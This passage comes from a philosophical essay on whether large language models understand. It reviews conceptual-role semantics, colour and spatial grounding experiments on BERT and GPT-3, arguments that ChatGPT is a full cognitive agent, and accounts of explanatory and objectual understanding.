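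An LLM also may not have one stable set of inferential roles. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a 2023 study in which Siddharth Suresh and colleagues found that people's concepts of tools, reptiles and amphibians had a coherent structure, while those of the LLMs they tested did not. If a model places "lizard" close to "frog" when asked one way and far from it when asked another, it is hard to say which relations make up the word's meaning for the model. The study covered a narrow range of concepts and models from 2023 or earlier, so it would be worth repeating.

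One objection applies to people as much as to machines. If a word's meaning depends on all its connections, then any change to the network could change every meaning in it, and two people with different beliefs about the post would never quite mean the same by "letter". Millière and Buckner mention this problem along with a more specific worry about LLMs. Inferences have normative force, so someone who accepts "A and B" makes a mistake if they refuse to accept A. A model might merely tend to produce A after "A and B", without anything making that correct. The rules for "and" raise a version of this problem. If A and B are meaningful sentences, the rules take their meaning for granted. If they are only grammatical strings, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that some theorists might prefer, then Searle could follow the rules in his room without understanding them.

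Piantadosi and Hill rely on Ned Block's account of conceptual role, and Block thought that a role also had to connect with the senses and with behaviour. Havlík makes a similar point about inferentialism, which still has to link "This is a cat" to seeing a cat and to what people do next. On these fuller theories, a model that only reads and writes has at most the part of a role that lies between perception and action. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks the part of the role of "coconut" that concerns how coconuts look. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others. That position is reasonable, but it rules out a simple answer to whether text is enough.

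### Marconi's distinction

The philosopher Diego Marconi distinguished two abilities involved in knowing a word. Inferential competence connects words with other words, as when someone gives a synonym, follows a definition or draws a conclusion. Referential competence connects words with things, as when someone names an object or fetches the right one. A toddler might point to every stamp in a drawer without knowing what stamps are for, while someone who had only read about the postal system might explain their purpose but fail to recognize one. Brain damage can impair one ability and largely spare the other.

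Piantadosi and Hill's argument is about inferential competence, and Bender and Koller's demand that the octopus pick out a coconut is about referential competence, so both sides can be right about what they describe. How much referential competence matters depends on the word. Nobody can recognise a widow by sight. People find out whether a woman is one by asking her or checking a record, and they rely on knowing that a widow is a woman whose spouse has died. Using "coconut" or "red" depends much more on recognition. Models that take images can now name many things in photographs, so they have some referential competence too.

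Text-only models remain interesting because they show how much inferential competence can achieve by itself. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, argues that the question of grounding is empirical. Van Duijn and colleagues summarise her proposal as studying whether models' representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Colour is a good test case because researchers have measured how similar different colours look to people.

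### Comparing colour words with colours

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether colour words with similar vectors in text-trained models, including BERT, name similar colours. The study used a chart of 330 coloured chips, each of which 51 people had named. Every chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where the distance between two points corresponds to how different the colours look. For each of 18 common colour words, Abdou and colleagues averaged the positions of the chips that people had given that name. They then compared these averages with the models' vectors for the same words.

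They measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 when the colour words appeared in a fixed set of simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red". This means roughly that if you picked a colour and asked which of two others was closer to it, BERT's vectors would match human vision about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it was probably not an accident, but it was far from complete.

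Abdou and colleagues also trained a simple linear formula to predict a chip's position from the vectors of the words people had used for it. With BERT's vectors, the share of the variation that the formula explained was up to 0.76 higher than with shuffled colours. Raw counts of which words occur near each other reached about 0.72. On the first test, an older set of word vectors called FastText scored 0.23, almost the same as BERT. Text clearly contains information about how colours are related, and much of it is available to methods that nobody would credit with understanding. Larger versions of BERT did match colour space better than smaller ones, and the smallest scored only 0.08.

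Abdou and colleagues found that colour words that occurred more often in statements like "The banana is yellow" did not match colour space any better, which bears on the idea that assertions teach meaning. Colour words that often occurred in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" matched it less well, presumably because such phrases give little information about how anything looks. Abdou and colleagues also mention research in which people blind from birth had a striking grasp of which colours are similar. People can evidently learn a good deal about colour through language, though unlike BERT they have other senses.

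Two years later, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, tried the comparison on 953,522 colour descriptions from a website where people invent names for colours, such as "mustard taxi yellow" and "mysterious skyscape". The match between vectors and colours was low, and it fell further as the descriptions became more subjective. Yet the same models did surprisingly well, even on subjective names, at filling in a missing comparison, such as whether "rotten meat red" is darker or lighter than "ripe red pepper". Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models had learned some structure from language but couldn't translate it into colours, and they take the mixed results as further evidence that grounding is needed. But sighted people may not agree on the colour of a mysterious skyscape either, so the names themselves may partly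 explain the drop.

### Teaching a model which way is north

If a text-only model already has the right relations among its concepts, a few examples might be enough to connect the whole set to something new. A lost walker who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether language models could do the same. They made small grids of 0s with a single 1, and labelled each with a word for the 1's position, such as "northeast" or "left". After a series of labelled grids, a model had to label another one. For colours, they used 367 named colours and replaced the grids with the three numbers that computers use to specify a colour.

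Because a model might have seen many such labels during training, Patel and Pavlick repeated the tests with rotated labels, so that "north" might mark the east side of the grid while "south" marked the west. A model that relies on how the directions are related should still succeed, but memorised labels would not help. They also assigned labels at random, which destroyed the relations. Four versions of GPT-2 did little better than guessing in most tests. GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than the largest GPT-2, did much better. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-3's first answer was right.

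| What GPT-3 had to label | Original labels | Rotated labels | Random labels | Guessing among the domain's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, spatial words shown in the examples | 45 | 44 | 16 | 16 |
| New grids, compass directions shown in the examples | 43 | 46 | 18 | 13 |
| Spatial words missing from the examples | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions missing from the examples | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
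| Colours missing from the examples | 23 | 21 | 11 | 0 |

GPT-3 was wrong most of the time, even though the scoring was generous enough to count "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But rotating the labels made almost no difference, while randomising them lowered its scores sharply. This is good evidence that GPT-3 was using relations among the words. It is weaker evidence about grounding, because the "world" in these tests was text. GPT-3 had connected words with patterns of digits, without any experience of moving through space.

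### Does a matching structure pick out the world?

Some philosophers use results like these to argue that a text-only model can represent things outside language:

1. Text-trained models have internal states that are related to one another in much the way that colours, places or directions are.
2. An internal state can represent something by occupying the corresponding position in a corresponding structure.
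3. Therefore some of the models' internal states represent colours, places or directions.

A map illustrates premise 2. The dot for Madrid represents Madrid partly because it is in the right place relative to the other dots, although it doesn't look like a city. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, cites both experiments to support an argument of this kind. He describes the match as partial, which seems right given Abdou and colleagues' figures.

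The problem is that one structure can match many things, as the toy railway showed with Chalmers's subway example. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised this problem for Bertrand Russell's view that physics tells us only about the world's structure. A subway map, for example, has the same structure as a pile of pebbles, one for each station, if we can pair pebbles with stations however we like and call two pebbles "connected" whenever their stations are. So structure alone can't make a network's states about the subway.

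Patel and Pavlick's rotated labels illustrate a milder form of the problem. GPT-3 handled them as easily as the original ones because rotation preserves the relations among the directions. For the same reason, those relations can't determine which way is north. A full corpus contains more information, such as that the sun rises in the east and that polar bears live in the far north, but these sentences, like the definitions in Harnad's dictionary, only link words to other words.

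The pebble example does not fully answer the structural argument. The pebbles' "connections" are an arbitrary list, but researchers needed only a simple formula or a handful of examples to relate models' vectors to colours they had held back. An arbitrary pairing would not let anyone predict the next case, and GPT-3 did poorly with random labels. Researchers have also found that the vectors of larger language models line up better with those of vision models trained separately on images. These findings rule out most of the pairings that Newman's objection allows, though a few neat alternatives, like the rotated compass, may remain.

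A defender can add causation to choose among the things that fit the same structure. A map of Madrid is about Madrid, and not about an exact replica in another galaxy, because the mapmaker surveyed Madrid. Similarly, people who saw colours wrote the text from which BERT learned. This makes the argument much more convincing, but it is no longer purely structural, and it depends on the externalist idea that a history of use can connect words with things.

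### Meaning as use

Lyre combines theories of meaning by sorting them into three groups and taking a kind of grounding from each. Functional grounding comes from inferential-role theories. A bishop in chess refers to nothing, and it is a bishop because it moves and captures diagonally. A program that learns the patterns of play has functional grounding in chess. An LLM acquires functional grounding in language by learning, for example, that "Ants are insects" implies "Ants are animals".

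The idea of social grounding comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that in a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. By "use" he meant what people do with words together, such as giving orders, telling jokes and asking for things, in a community where others can correct them. Use in this sense involves more than one person's pattern of inferences. Lyre thinks that LLMs gain social grounding as people include them in conversation and rely on what they say, much as children gradually join a language community. Training on people's judgments gives them some initial social grounding.

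Text-only models have the third kind of grounding, causal grounding, only indirectly: people who were in contact with the world wrote their training data, and the models recover some of the world's structure from it. Lyre concludes that the LLMs of early 2024 had reasonable functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding, and that they therefore understood language "at least in an elementary sense".

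He also argues that grounding comes in degrees. Newborns have little or none, and people can lose it through dementia. He imagines Papageno, who has grown up in an almost empty room with books, newspapers, a radio and a telephone, but no pictures. Later versions of Papageno get images, then direct perception, and finally a body that can move and act. It would be odd to say that the first Papageno means nothing by his words and that he starts to mean something once he gets images.

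The thought experiment gives good reason to think that causal contact is a matter of degree. It is less helpful in deciding whether an LLM has enough of it, because Papageno, like the isolated Izzy, is a human being who presumably wants things and talks to people on the phone. Lyre also gives no way to measure the three kinds of grounding or weigh them against each other, so a sceptic could accept all his ratings and still deny that they add up to understanding. Social grounding may also depend more on us than on the model. If people trusted a horoscope generator and consulted it daily, it would become part of their linguistic practices, but that would not make it understand astrology.

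A follower of Wittgenstein could answer that the relevant kind of participation includes correcting others and accepting correction, as well as producing sentences that others find useful. Competent speakers take back what they said when someone shows that it was wrong, and they object when others misuse a word. Chatbots do both, though they also sometimes give way to a user who is mistaken. People can investigate how well chatbots do this by talking to them.

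### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that people who talk to ChatGPT already know that it understands them. In their view, the right place to begin is with plain observations and not with a theory of meaning or a description of the network. Someone asks for the capital of France, and ChatGPT understands the question and tells them. If it wrongly attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and the user says that Gareth Evans wrote it, it acknowledges the mistake. From there the argument is short:

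1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. Anything that does this has many other mental features. Understanding English questions requires knowing what English words mean, and reliably answering questions on a topic requires knowledge and so beliefs. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
3. Therefore ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

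They call the conclusion the Whole Hog Thesis. Their argument needs only that each step is reasonable unless someone has strong evidence against it. They say they are not functionalists, and they don't claim that the links in premise 2 are part of the nature of the mind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept something close to one of these links but argue in the opposite direction, from a lack of intentions to a lack of meaning. The argument from observation is therefore only as strong as premise 1. If it is more certain that ChatGPT answers questions than that it lacks intentions, Cappelen and Dever are reasoning in the right direction.

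Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say ChatGPT understands them mean it literally, because people readily take back loose talk. Someone who calls their fridge angry will admit, if challenged, that they only meant the ice machine keeps turning off. But if they say ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London, they will usually stand by it and describe the instructions. This is decent evidence that people mean what they say, but not that they are right, since some of Eliza's users would have stood by their claims too.

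A more serious objection is that the argument begs the question. Sceptics dispute whether ChatGPT understands, and premise 1 seems to assume that it does. Cappelen and Dever raise this objection themselves, noting that a prosecutor can't offer the claim that Jones murdered Smith as evidence of Jones's guilt, and that citing sightings of the Loch Ness monster won't persuade anyone who doubts it exists. They reply that no starting point will convince everyone, and that their own is a reaction that most people with no theory to defend share. They add that economists and sociologists explain what people do by their beliefs and desires without first examining their brains, so excluding such evidence for LLMs would need a special justification.

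Cappelen and Dever's reply shows that someone with no prior view may reasonably start from premise 1. But there is special reason to be cautious about LLMs, because Titus's Statistical Hypothesis could explain their answers without understanding. No similar explanation is available for an economist's consumers. Block's look-up table would also pass an hour-long inspection. Cappelen and Dever allow that later evidence can overturn an observation, yet they say their own answers don't depend on any details of ChatGPT's inner workings. The look-up table suggests that some of those details matter.

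### Tests of comprehension

If using words competently is enough for understanding them, a carefully designed test is better evidence than a casual chat. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024), Vittoria Dentella and colleagues gave seven language models, including GPT-4, questions about short texts written with common grammatical constructions, along the lines of "Ann thanked Ben, and Carla was thanked by Ben. Did Ben thank Carla?" They asked each question several times and also tested 400 people. Taken together, the models were about as accurate as guessing, and often changed their answers when asked again. People did considerably better, and the models made mistakes people don't usually make.

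The instability is perhaps the more telling result, because a person who knows what "thanked by" means can reliably say who thanked whom. However, an average over seven models is weak evidence about the best of them, and since all seven date from 2024 or earlier, we can't infer from the scores how the models of 2026 would do.

Researchers also disagree about whether to test models by asking them questions at all. In an earlier study, Dentella and two colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and the models tended to answer yes whether they were or not. Jennifer Hu and colleagues re-examined the same sentences by comparing the probabilities that models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions, and found that these matched human judgments quite closely. A model may therefore be sensitive to a difference that its answers don't reliably reflect. This reply is stronger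 for grammar than for comprehension, because answering a question about what a text says is one of the ordinary uses of language. On a use theory, failing to answer it counts against the model even if the model contains the right information.

Cappelen and Dever would warn against concluding too much from such failures. They point out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that children have minds. But a child who regularly confuses who thanked whom may well not have learned how "thanked by" works. Errors are much weaker evidence about whether a system understands anything at all than about whether it understands the particular words and constructions involved.

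Millière and Buckner describe the general problem as the difference between performance and competence. A model may fail for reasons unrelated to its grasp of the sentence, such as an unfamiliar answer format. It may also succeed because it has seen the test or found a shortcut, as BERT did. They recommend new test items, tight controls on superficial cues, and experiments on the model's internal workings. To test "postage stamp" this way, researchers would ask about the numbered ribbon as well as ordinary stamps, and change the wording and the rules of the imaginary post office to see whether the answers change when they should.

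## Explanatory and objectual understanding

Asking someone what would happen if a post office changed its rules helps show whether they know what "postage stamp" means. Similar questions can show whether they understand how the post works, or why a letter went to the wrong town. Philosophers have written a great deal about this other sort of understanding since the 1990s, mostly without language models in mind. Until then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), epistemologists had concentrated on knowledge, often of isolated facts. Anyone can learn that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing why or when it will stop. Understanding seems harder to acquire, and it usually involves seeing how things are connected.

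### What if things had been different?

The philosopher of science James Woodward ties explanation to questions about what would have happened under other conditions. Siegel summarizes the view in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, writing that if X explains Y, then changing X can predictably bring about, prevent or alter Y.

Explanatory understanding differs from prediction, as a barometer shows. Its needle drops before a storm, so it is useful for predicting the weather. But pushing the needle back up wouldn't prevent the storm, whereas the storm probably wouldn't have formed if the air pressure had stayed high. The low pressure, unlike the needle, therefore helps explain the storm. A person who has only noticed that storms follow low readings may wrongly think that pushing the needle up would prevent one.

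Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, proposes a "simple view" on which a person understands why something happens exactly when they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. He treats an explanation as a set of propositions with a certain structure, such as the steps of an argument or of a causal process. The person must grasp that the propositions are true and how they fit together, but they need not be able to come up with the explanation themselves. Many people understand the tides, for example, although they could never have worked out the explanation from the physics of gravity.

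The philosopher Alison Hills expects people to do more with what they understand. Suppose that p is true because of q. In her account, someone who understands why p can, in the right circumstances:

- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain why p in their own words
- conclude from q that p
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, where q and p are slightly different
- identify q as the explanation when told that p
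- find the right explanation in a similar case too

One of her examples is that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. I could accept this on a friend's word with only a dim idea of how the two are connected. If I understood it, I could work out that the same reason gives little support for giving to a charity that buys better seats for opera-goers.

It is unclear how much a person must grasp to understand something at all. Bradford Skow considers someone who knows that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid. He thinks they don't understand why it turned red unless they also have some idea of how acid does this. Stephen Grimm replies that this requirement would rule out most everyday understanding. People seem to understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few know anything about the chemistry. A sensible compromise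 is that these people do understand, but not very much.

### How a subject hangs together

Jonathan Kvanvig, who helped revive the topic, describes understanding a subject as grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections among pieces of information about it. Someone who memorised every date in the American Civil War but couldn't say how the events were related would not understand the war. In *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, Grimm (2005) complains that philosophers usually don't explain what "seeing" or "grasping" such connections involves. He suggests starting with the why-questions that make people want to understand something.

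In later work, Grimm holds that people grasp a structure in the world whose parts depend on one another. He compares the way they represent it to a map with arrows from causes to effects, where each point can take different values. On a map of preeclampsia, arrows would lead from the placenta's poor blood supply to the damaged vessel linings, and from there to the high blood pressure and the protein in the urine. A student who grasps this map can change one value in her head and follow the arrows to see that a drug that relaxes the blood vessels should lower the pressure without curing the disease, and that delivering the placenta removes the source of both the high pressure and the protein.

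Kvanvig's connections hold among a person's pieces of information, while Grimm's hold among things in the world. The two philosophers therefore give different reasons why someone who believes a highly coherent conspiracy theory lacks understanding. Kvanvig also requires the information to be true, whereas for Grimm the conspiracy theorist hasn't grasped any real connections.

Catherine Elgin puts more weight on how people use their understanding. She thinks that a person who grasps how things are connected can apply that grasp to new cases and draw new inferences. She also thinks that science and art often aim at understanding, and that understanding need not consist entirely of truths.

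Daniel Wilkenfeld explains understanding in terms of data compression. As Wei (2026) describes it in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, a person who understands something has a compact representation of its structure, from which they can recover the facts they need, rather than a long list of separate facts. Astronomers, for example, once relied on long tables of planetary positions. Kepler's laws let them calculate the positions from a few numbers per planet, and Newton's laws covered the planets, the tides and falling apples together. Compression alone isn't enough, since a compressed file on a laptop doesn't understand its contents. Wilkenfeld therefore requires that the representation be useful to whoever has it, which is why Chen and colleagues describe his account as a mixture of internal representation and ability.

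### Is understanding a subject just understanding many whys?

Some philosophers think that objectual understanding reduces to explanatory understanding. Kareem Khalifa defends this view and also holds that understanding why something is so amounts to knowing a correct explanation of it. Strevens makes the similar claim that there is no scientific understanding without explanation. Kvanvig instead treats explanatory understanding as one kind of objectual understanding. Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, argues that neither reduces to the other.

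A medical student might understand why a patient with preeclampsia has high blood pressure and why she has protein in her urine, but never have noticed that both come from the same damage. He has two explanations but still seems to be missing something about the disease. Khalifa could answer that the student is missing a third explanation, of why the two signs appear together. The same answer is available whenever the missing connection is explanatory, so a clean counterexample is hard to find.

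The better candidates involve other connections. A botanist who knows how thousands of plants are related may understand the plant kingdom quite well without being able to say why it divides up as it does. Strevens considers a fundamental theory such as general relativity, which has no deeper explanation if it really is fundamental. He says physicists still understand it, but in a different sense, because they can use it to explain other things. That keeps the link with explanation, but the physicists' understanding now looks rather like a grasp of how a whole subject fits together.

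Whoever is right, the distinction between explanatory and objectual understanding is useful when testing people. A good answer to one why-question is decent evidence that a student understands why that thing is so, but poor evidence that she understands the subject as a whole.

### Following the sentences without the physics

Strevens describes someone who knows Newton's laws and knows from a reliable source that these laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but cannot see how. Strevens concludes that this person doesn't understand Kepler's laws, even though they know every proposition in a correct explanation.

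Such a reader could follow every sentence in a chapter on orbits. They could paraphrase "A line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times", translate it, and notice if the next page contradicted it. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, this law would still hold, because it depends only on the force pointing towards the Sun. But the planets would no longer generally follow ellipses, because ellipses depend on how the force weakens with distance. A reader who has only followed the sentences has no way to work out either result unless the chapter states it.

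A defender of the semantic framing can reply that the reader doesn't fully understand the sentences either. Strevens also mentions a person who knows that Newton's second law is true but grasps little of its content, and that person's trouble seems to be at least partly with meaning. If the meaning of "force" lies in its inferential role, then anyone who fully grasps the word can draw some of the inferences that physicists draw. This narrows the gap between understanding the text and understanding the physics but doesn't close it, because if people had to derive Kepler's laws before they knew what "force" and "planet" meant, hardly anybody would understand these words.

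### Understanding the engine but not the manual

A person can also understand a thing without understanding the language used to describe it. A mechanic who reads no Korean may be unable to follow the manual for a Korean engine. She can still understand the engine, even if she has never seen the model before, and predict how a stuck valve would affect the rest of it.

One could object that the mechanic is merely good at fixing engines. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, treats understanding how to do something as a third kind of understanding, alongside explanatory and objectual understanding. He thinks it requires skills, which people learn and deliberately control, rather than just any ability. Learning to find tumours in X-rays adds to a radiologist's understanding, whereas having sharper eyesight doesn't. Stuart doubts that any current or near-future algorithm has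 this kind of understanding. The mechanic surely has it. But if she can also say which changes to the engine would make a difference and which wouldn't, she meets Woodward's standard too, and it would be odd to deny that she understands why the engine behaves as it does.

The mechanic presumably speaks Portuguese, so her case shows only that she doesn't need the language of the manual. Peter Lipton's example of an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, goes further. From Earth, Mars sometimes seems to stop and move backwards against the stars. This happens when the Earth, on the inner orbit, overtakes Mars. Someone who plays with an orrery can come to see why, but might be unable to put it into words and have to show you the orrery instead. Lipton concluded that they understand why Mars seems to reverse without having an explanation, because an explanation must be something a person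 can state. Strevens answers that they have grasped an explanation but can't communicate it.

Both replies allow that someone can understand a thing without being able to put it into words. Hills's list is stricter, since it includes explaining things in one's own words. Linda Zagzebski also thinks that people who understand something can give reasons, and it sounds strange to say that a historian understands the Civil War but can't tell you anything about it. Perhaps this depends on the subject. People can use their hands to show what they know about engines and planets, but that is much harder with the causes of a war.

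### What is grasping?

In all these accounts, a person who understands "grasps" or "sees" something, but few of the accounts explain what that involves. Strevens admitted in 2013 that he had no account of grasping. He described it as a direct mental apprehension and called its nature perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. He argued that it had to be more than knowledge, because a person can know that water is H₂O even if "H₂O" is just a symbol for some molecule to them.

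Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, later answered that, roughly, a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. This brings explanatory understanding closer to Marconi's referential competence. On this view, someone who could not recognise an acid in any way would have a poor grasp of why the litmus paper turned red, however well they could recite the chemistry.

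Others identify grasping with the ability to reason. Grimm holds that a map whose values can change requires a mind that can follow the changes. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, people come to understand something by making inferences about the explanations they receive, which lets them build a mental model with the right causal and logical properties.

Sullivan, in *Understanding*, takes a deflationary view. She accepts that understanding why involves abilities but argues that they are of the same kind as those in ordinary knowledge. To know that a traffic light is red, I must be able to get it right if the light changes. Khalifa likewise calls the abilities "especially unspecial". They may both be right that the abilities are of an ordinary kind. Even so, keeping track of one traffic light is much easier than working out how a change in one part of an engine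 will affect the others, and testing whether someone can do the easier task would be a poor test of whether they can do the harder one.

### Does understanding have to be true to the facts?

Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Suppose their explanation is coherent and they grasp every part of it. Strevens says, and most people would agree, that they still don't understand how the canyon formed, because the explanation is wrong.

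Many of the best scientific explanations contain statements that nobody thinks are true, which makes it harder to maintain that understanding must be factive, that is, consist of truths. Economists describe perfectly rational people, and the standard model of a gas leaves out the forces between distant molecules. Elgin concludes that understanding doesn't have to be factive. She compares an idealised model to a paint sample in a hardware store, from which you can learn about a shade of yellow even if the sample's own colour is slightly off.

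Strevens replies that people read idealised models too literally. He argues that when physicists set the long-range forces to zero, they mean that those forces make no difference to the behaviour they want to explain, which is true. His reading works well for gases but is more worrying for economics. It implies that a model with perfectly rational people explains something only if human irrationality makes no difference to it, and Strevens grants that in many cases this is far from obvious.

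He also separates understanding a theory from understanding the world. Historians of chemistry understand the eighteenth-century theory that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn. They can use the theory to produce the explanations its supporters would have given. But the phlogiston theorists did not understand combustion, since there is no phlogiston. So a correct answer about what a theory implies shows an understanding of the theory, even if the theory is false.

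### Belief, luck and the feeling of understanding

Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Knowledge usually requires belief, and philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest that accounts of this type could be extended to machines by counting internal representations other than beliefs that have the same causal or explanatory content. Baumberger denies that understanding is a kind of knowledge but still thinks it requires some commitment to what one grasps.

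Grimm's argument relies partly on cases where someone is right by luck. If you read the right time from a clock that happens to have stopped twelve hours ago, you have a true belief and a good reason for it, but most philosophers would say that you don't know the time. Grimm thinks that luck can spoil understanding in the same way. Kvanvig disagrees, and imagines a reader with dyslexia whose book on Comanche history is full of errors, all of which the reader's misreadings happen to correct. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the subject, because understanding depends on how the information fits together, not on how the reader got it. Other philosophers find that hard to believe. The dispute affects whether we can judge someone's understanding from what they can do now, or also need to know how they acquired it.

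The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. People often think they know how the pedals of a bicycle drive it forward, or how a helicopter gets off the ground, but get it badly wrong when they try to explain. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for real understanding, and his argument did much to make the topic respectable. Consciousness may still matter, however. Chen and colleagues mention philosophers who think that understanding may require the conscious experience of imagining. Reading that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth gives you a fact, but seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn seems to add something. It is hard to say whether this deepens your understanding or only makes it more vivid, because someone who had never pictured either object could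 still do all the calculations.

### Better and worse understanding

A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round understands, to some extent, why the Earth orbits the Sun. The same answer wouldn't be enough in a university seminar. Wei uses this example to point out that the standard is higher in the seminar, while the child's understanding is the same in both settings.

Wei has developed a logic for such standards. The formula Uᵢⁿφ means that person i meets the nth standard for understanding why φ is true. At level 1 the person knows some explanation of φ, and at level 2 they also have an explanation of why that explanation works, which is roughly what Skow wanted in the litmus case. Scientists usually meet some higher standard, and ideal understanding means meeting the standard at every finite level. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2022) list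 truth among the conditions for ideal understanding but argue that grasping is not a reasonable one.

Wei's logic does not specify what makes one standard of understanding higher than another. A higher standard could require more detail, better integration with other knowledge, or correct answers to a wider range of what-if questions. In practice, someone can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. An engineer may know the thermodynamics of an engine while a mechanic can predict more of what it will do on a cold morning, and there may be no single answer to which of them understands the engine better.

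### A table of falls and a formula

Chen and colleagues have a simple example in which two ways of ranking understanding disagree. Two imaginary systems predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of falls that people have observed. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t is the time, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On one test, LOOK-UP gives the right answer 83% of the time and EQUATION only 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores the air. It predicts a fall of about 44 metres in three seconds, for example, and a real object will have fallen somewhat less.

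A scientist they call Dr Benchmark thinks that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is, so she ranks LOOK-UP higher. Her colleague Dr Decode thinks the score is only indirect evidence of understanding. He ranks EQUATION higher because it represents how distance depends on time, including that doubling the time quadruples the distance, while LOOK-UP contains only a list of pairs.

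Dr Decode's view is what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having the right internal representations or procedures. On an ability-based account, it consists in what a system can do. Dr Benchmark holds a crude version of this account, and other versions don't support her ranking. If a test question is about 2.5 seconds and the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has nothing to return, while EQUATION does about as well as before. EQUATION therefore also ranks higher on an ability-based account that counts performance on new cases.

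Both accounts have difficulties. A person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation even though the person keeps misapplying it, and most of us would hesitate to say that they understood the law. So having the right model isn't enough if it doesn't affect what someone does. If understanding is instead an ability, it is hard to decide which ability a test has revealed. EQUATION's success might show some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Chen and colleagues add that a system's history could matter. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection with real falls, including the effects of air resistance, though that would hardly justify saying it understands gravity.

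EQUATION's advantage is also rather small. If someone can change the value of g, it will correctly predict that an object falls about 3.2 metres in two seconds on the Moon, instead of 19.6 on Earth. But nothing in it explains why the distance grows with the square of the time. A physics student can explain that a falling object speeds up steadily from 0 to gt, so its average speed is half of gt, and multiplying by the time gives the formula. A student who had only memorised the formula would be in much the same position as EQUATION, able to answer some what-if questions about falling objects but with no grasp of how falling objects fit into the rest of mechanics.

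The difference between the two accounts is clearer if we change the table. Suppose it contains the formula's results for every thousandth of a second up to ten seconds. The new LOOK-UP, like a tiny version of Block's machine, gives the same answers as EQUATION to every question within that range. On Wilkenfeld's view, EQUATION still has the better claim to understanding, because it does with one line what the table does with 10,000 entries. On an ability-based account, the two still differ in how they answer questions about times beyond ten seconds. Without such questions, we could tell which system is which only by looking inside.

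## The case against framing the question as one about language

Neither LOOK-UP nor EQUATION contains any words, yet people can sensibly disagree about which of them understands falling objects better. The usual question about LLMs, whether they grasp what words and sentences mean, may therefore not be the most useful one. Several recent philosophers use wider notions of understanding in their work on AI, though few of them argue directly against asking about language.

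### What the critics have written

Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to rejecting the semantic framing. He thinks "access to meaning" is too thin a definition of understanding to structure the debate, and he distinguishes four kinds of understanding: referential, inferential, pragmatic and experiential. But he broadens the question about language more than he replaces it, because many of his examples are still about words. For instance, he says that understanding "tree" means connecting it with something in the world, and that understanding "slippery" partly means having nearly fallen over.

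Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, complains that the two sides largely talk past each other because they have no shared account of understanding. His own account covers deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in general. He sets LLMs aside because they raise two questions that need answering in order, first whether a model understands human language and then whether that gives it a wider understanding of the world. He says that conflating them has confused the debate. So Freeborn accepts the question about language as a legitimate one, but thinks that answering it would leave the question about the world open.

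In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann oppose the view that LLMs rely entirely on superficial word statistics. They advise against asking where LLMs "as a class" belong, because a single model may use crude methods for one task and sophisticated ones for another. The lowest of their three levels of understanding, which they call conceptual understanding, is close to grasping what a word means. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (September 2026), they argued against people who never allow that LLMs understand, people who apply the human concept to them unchanged, and people who think the whole question pointless. They did not discuss whether the question should be about language. Their work supplies good material for a case against the semantic framing, but most of that case is a reconstruction that they might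 not accept.

### One set of facts, many verdicts

One complaint about the semantic question is that people's answers depend more on their theory of what fixes meaning than on anything they know about the model. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, provides good evidence for this, although he wants to answer the question, not replace it. He sorts published views by how they answer four yes-or-no questions:

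- Does an LLM have inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another?
- Does it have referential semantics, which connects expressions with the world, because of its internal structure?
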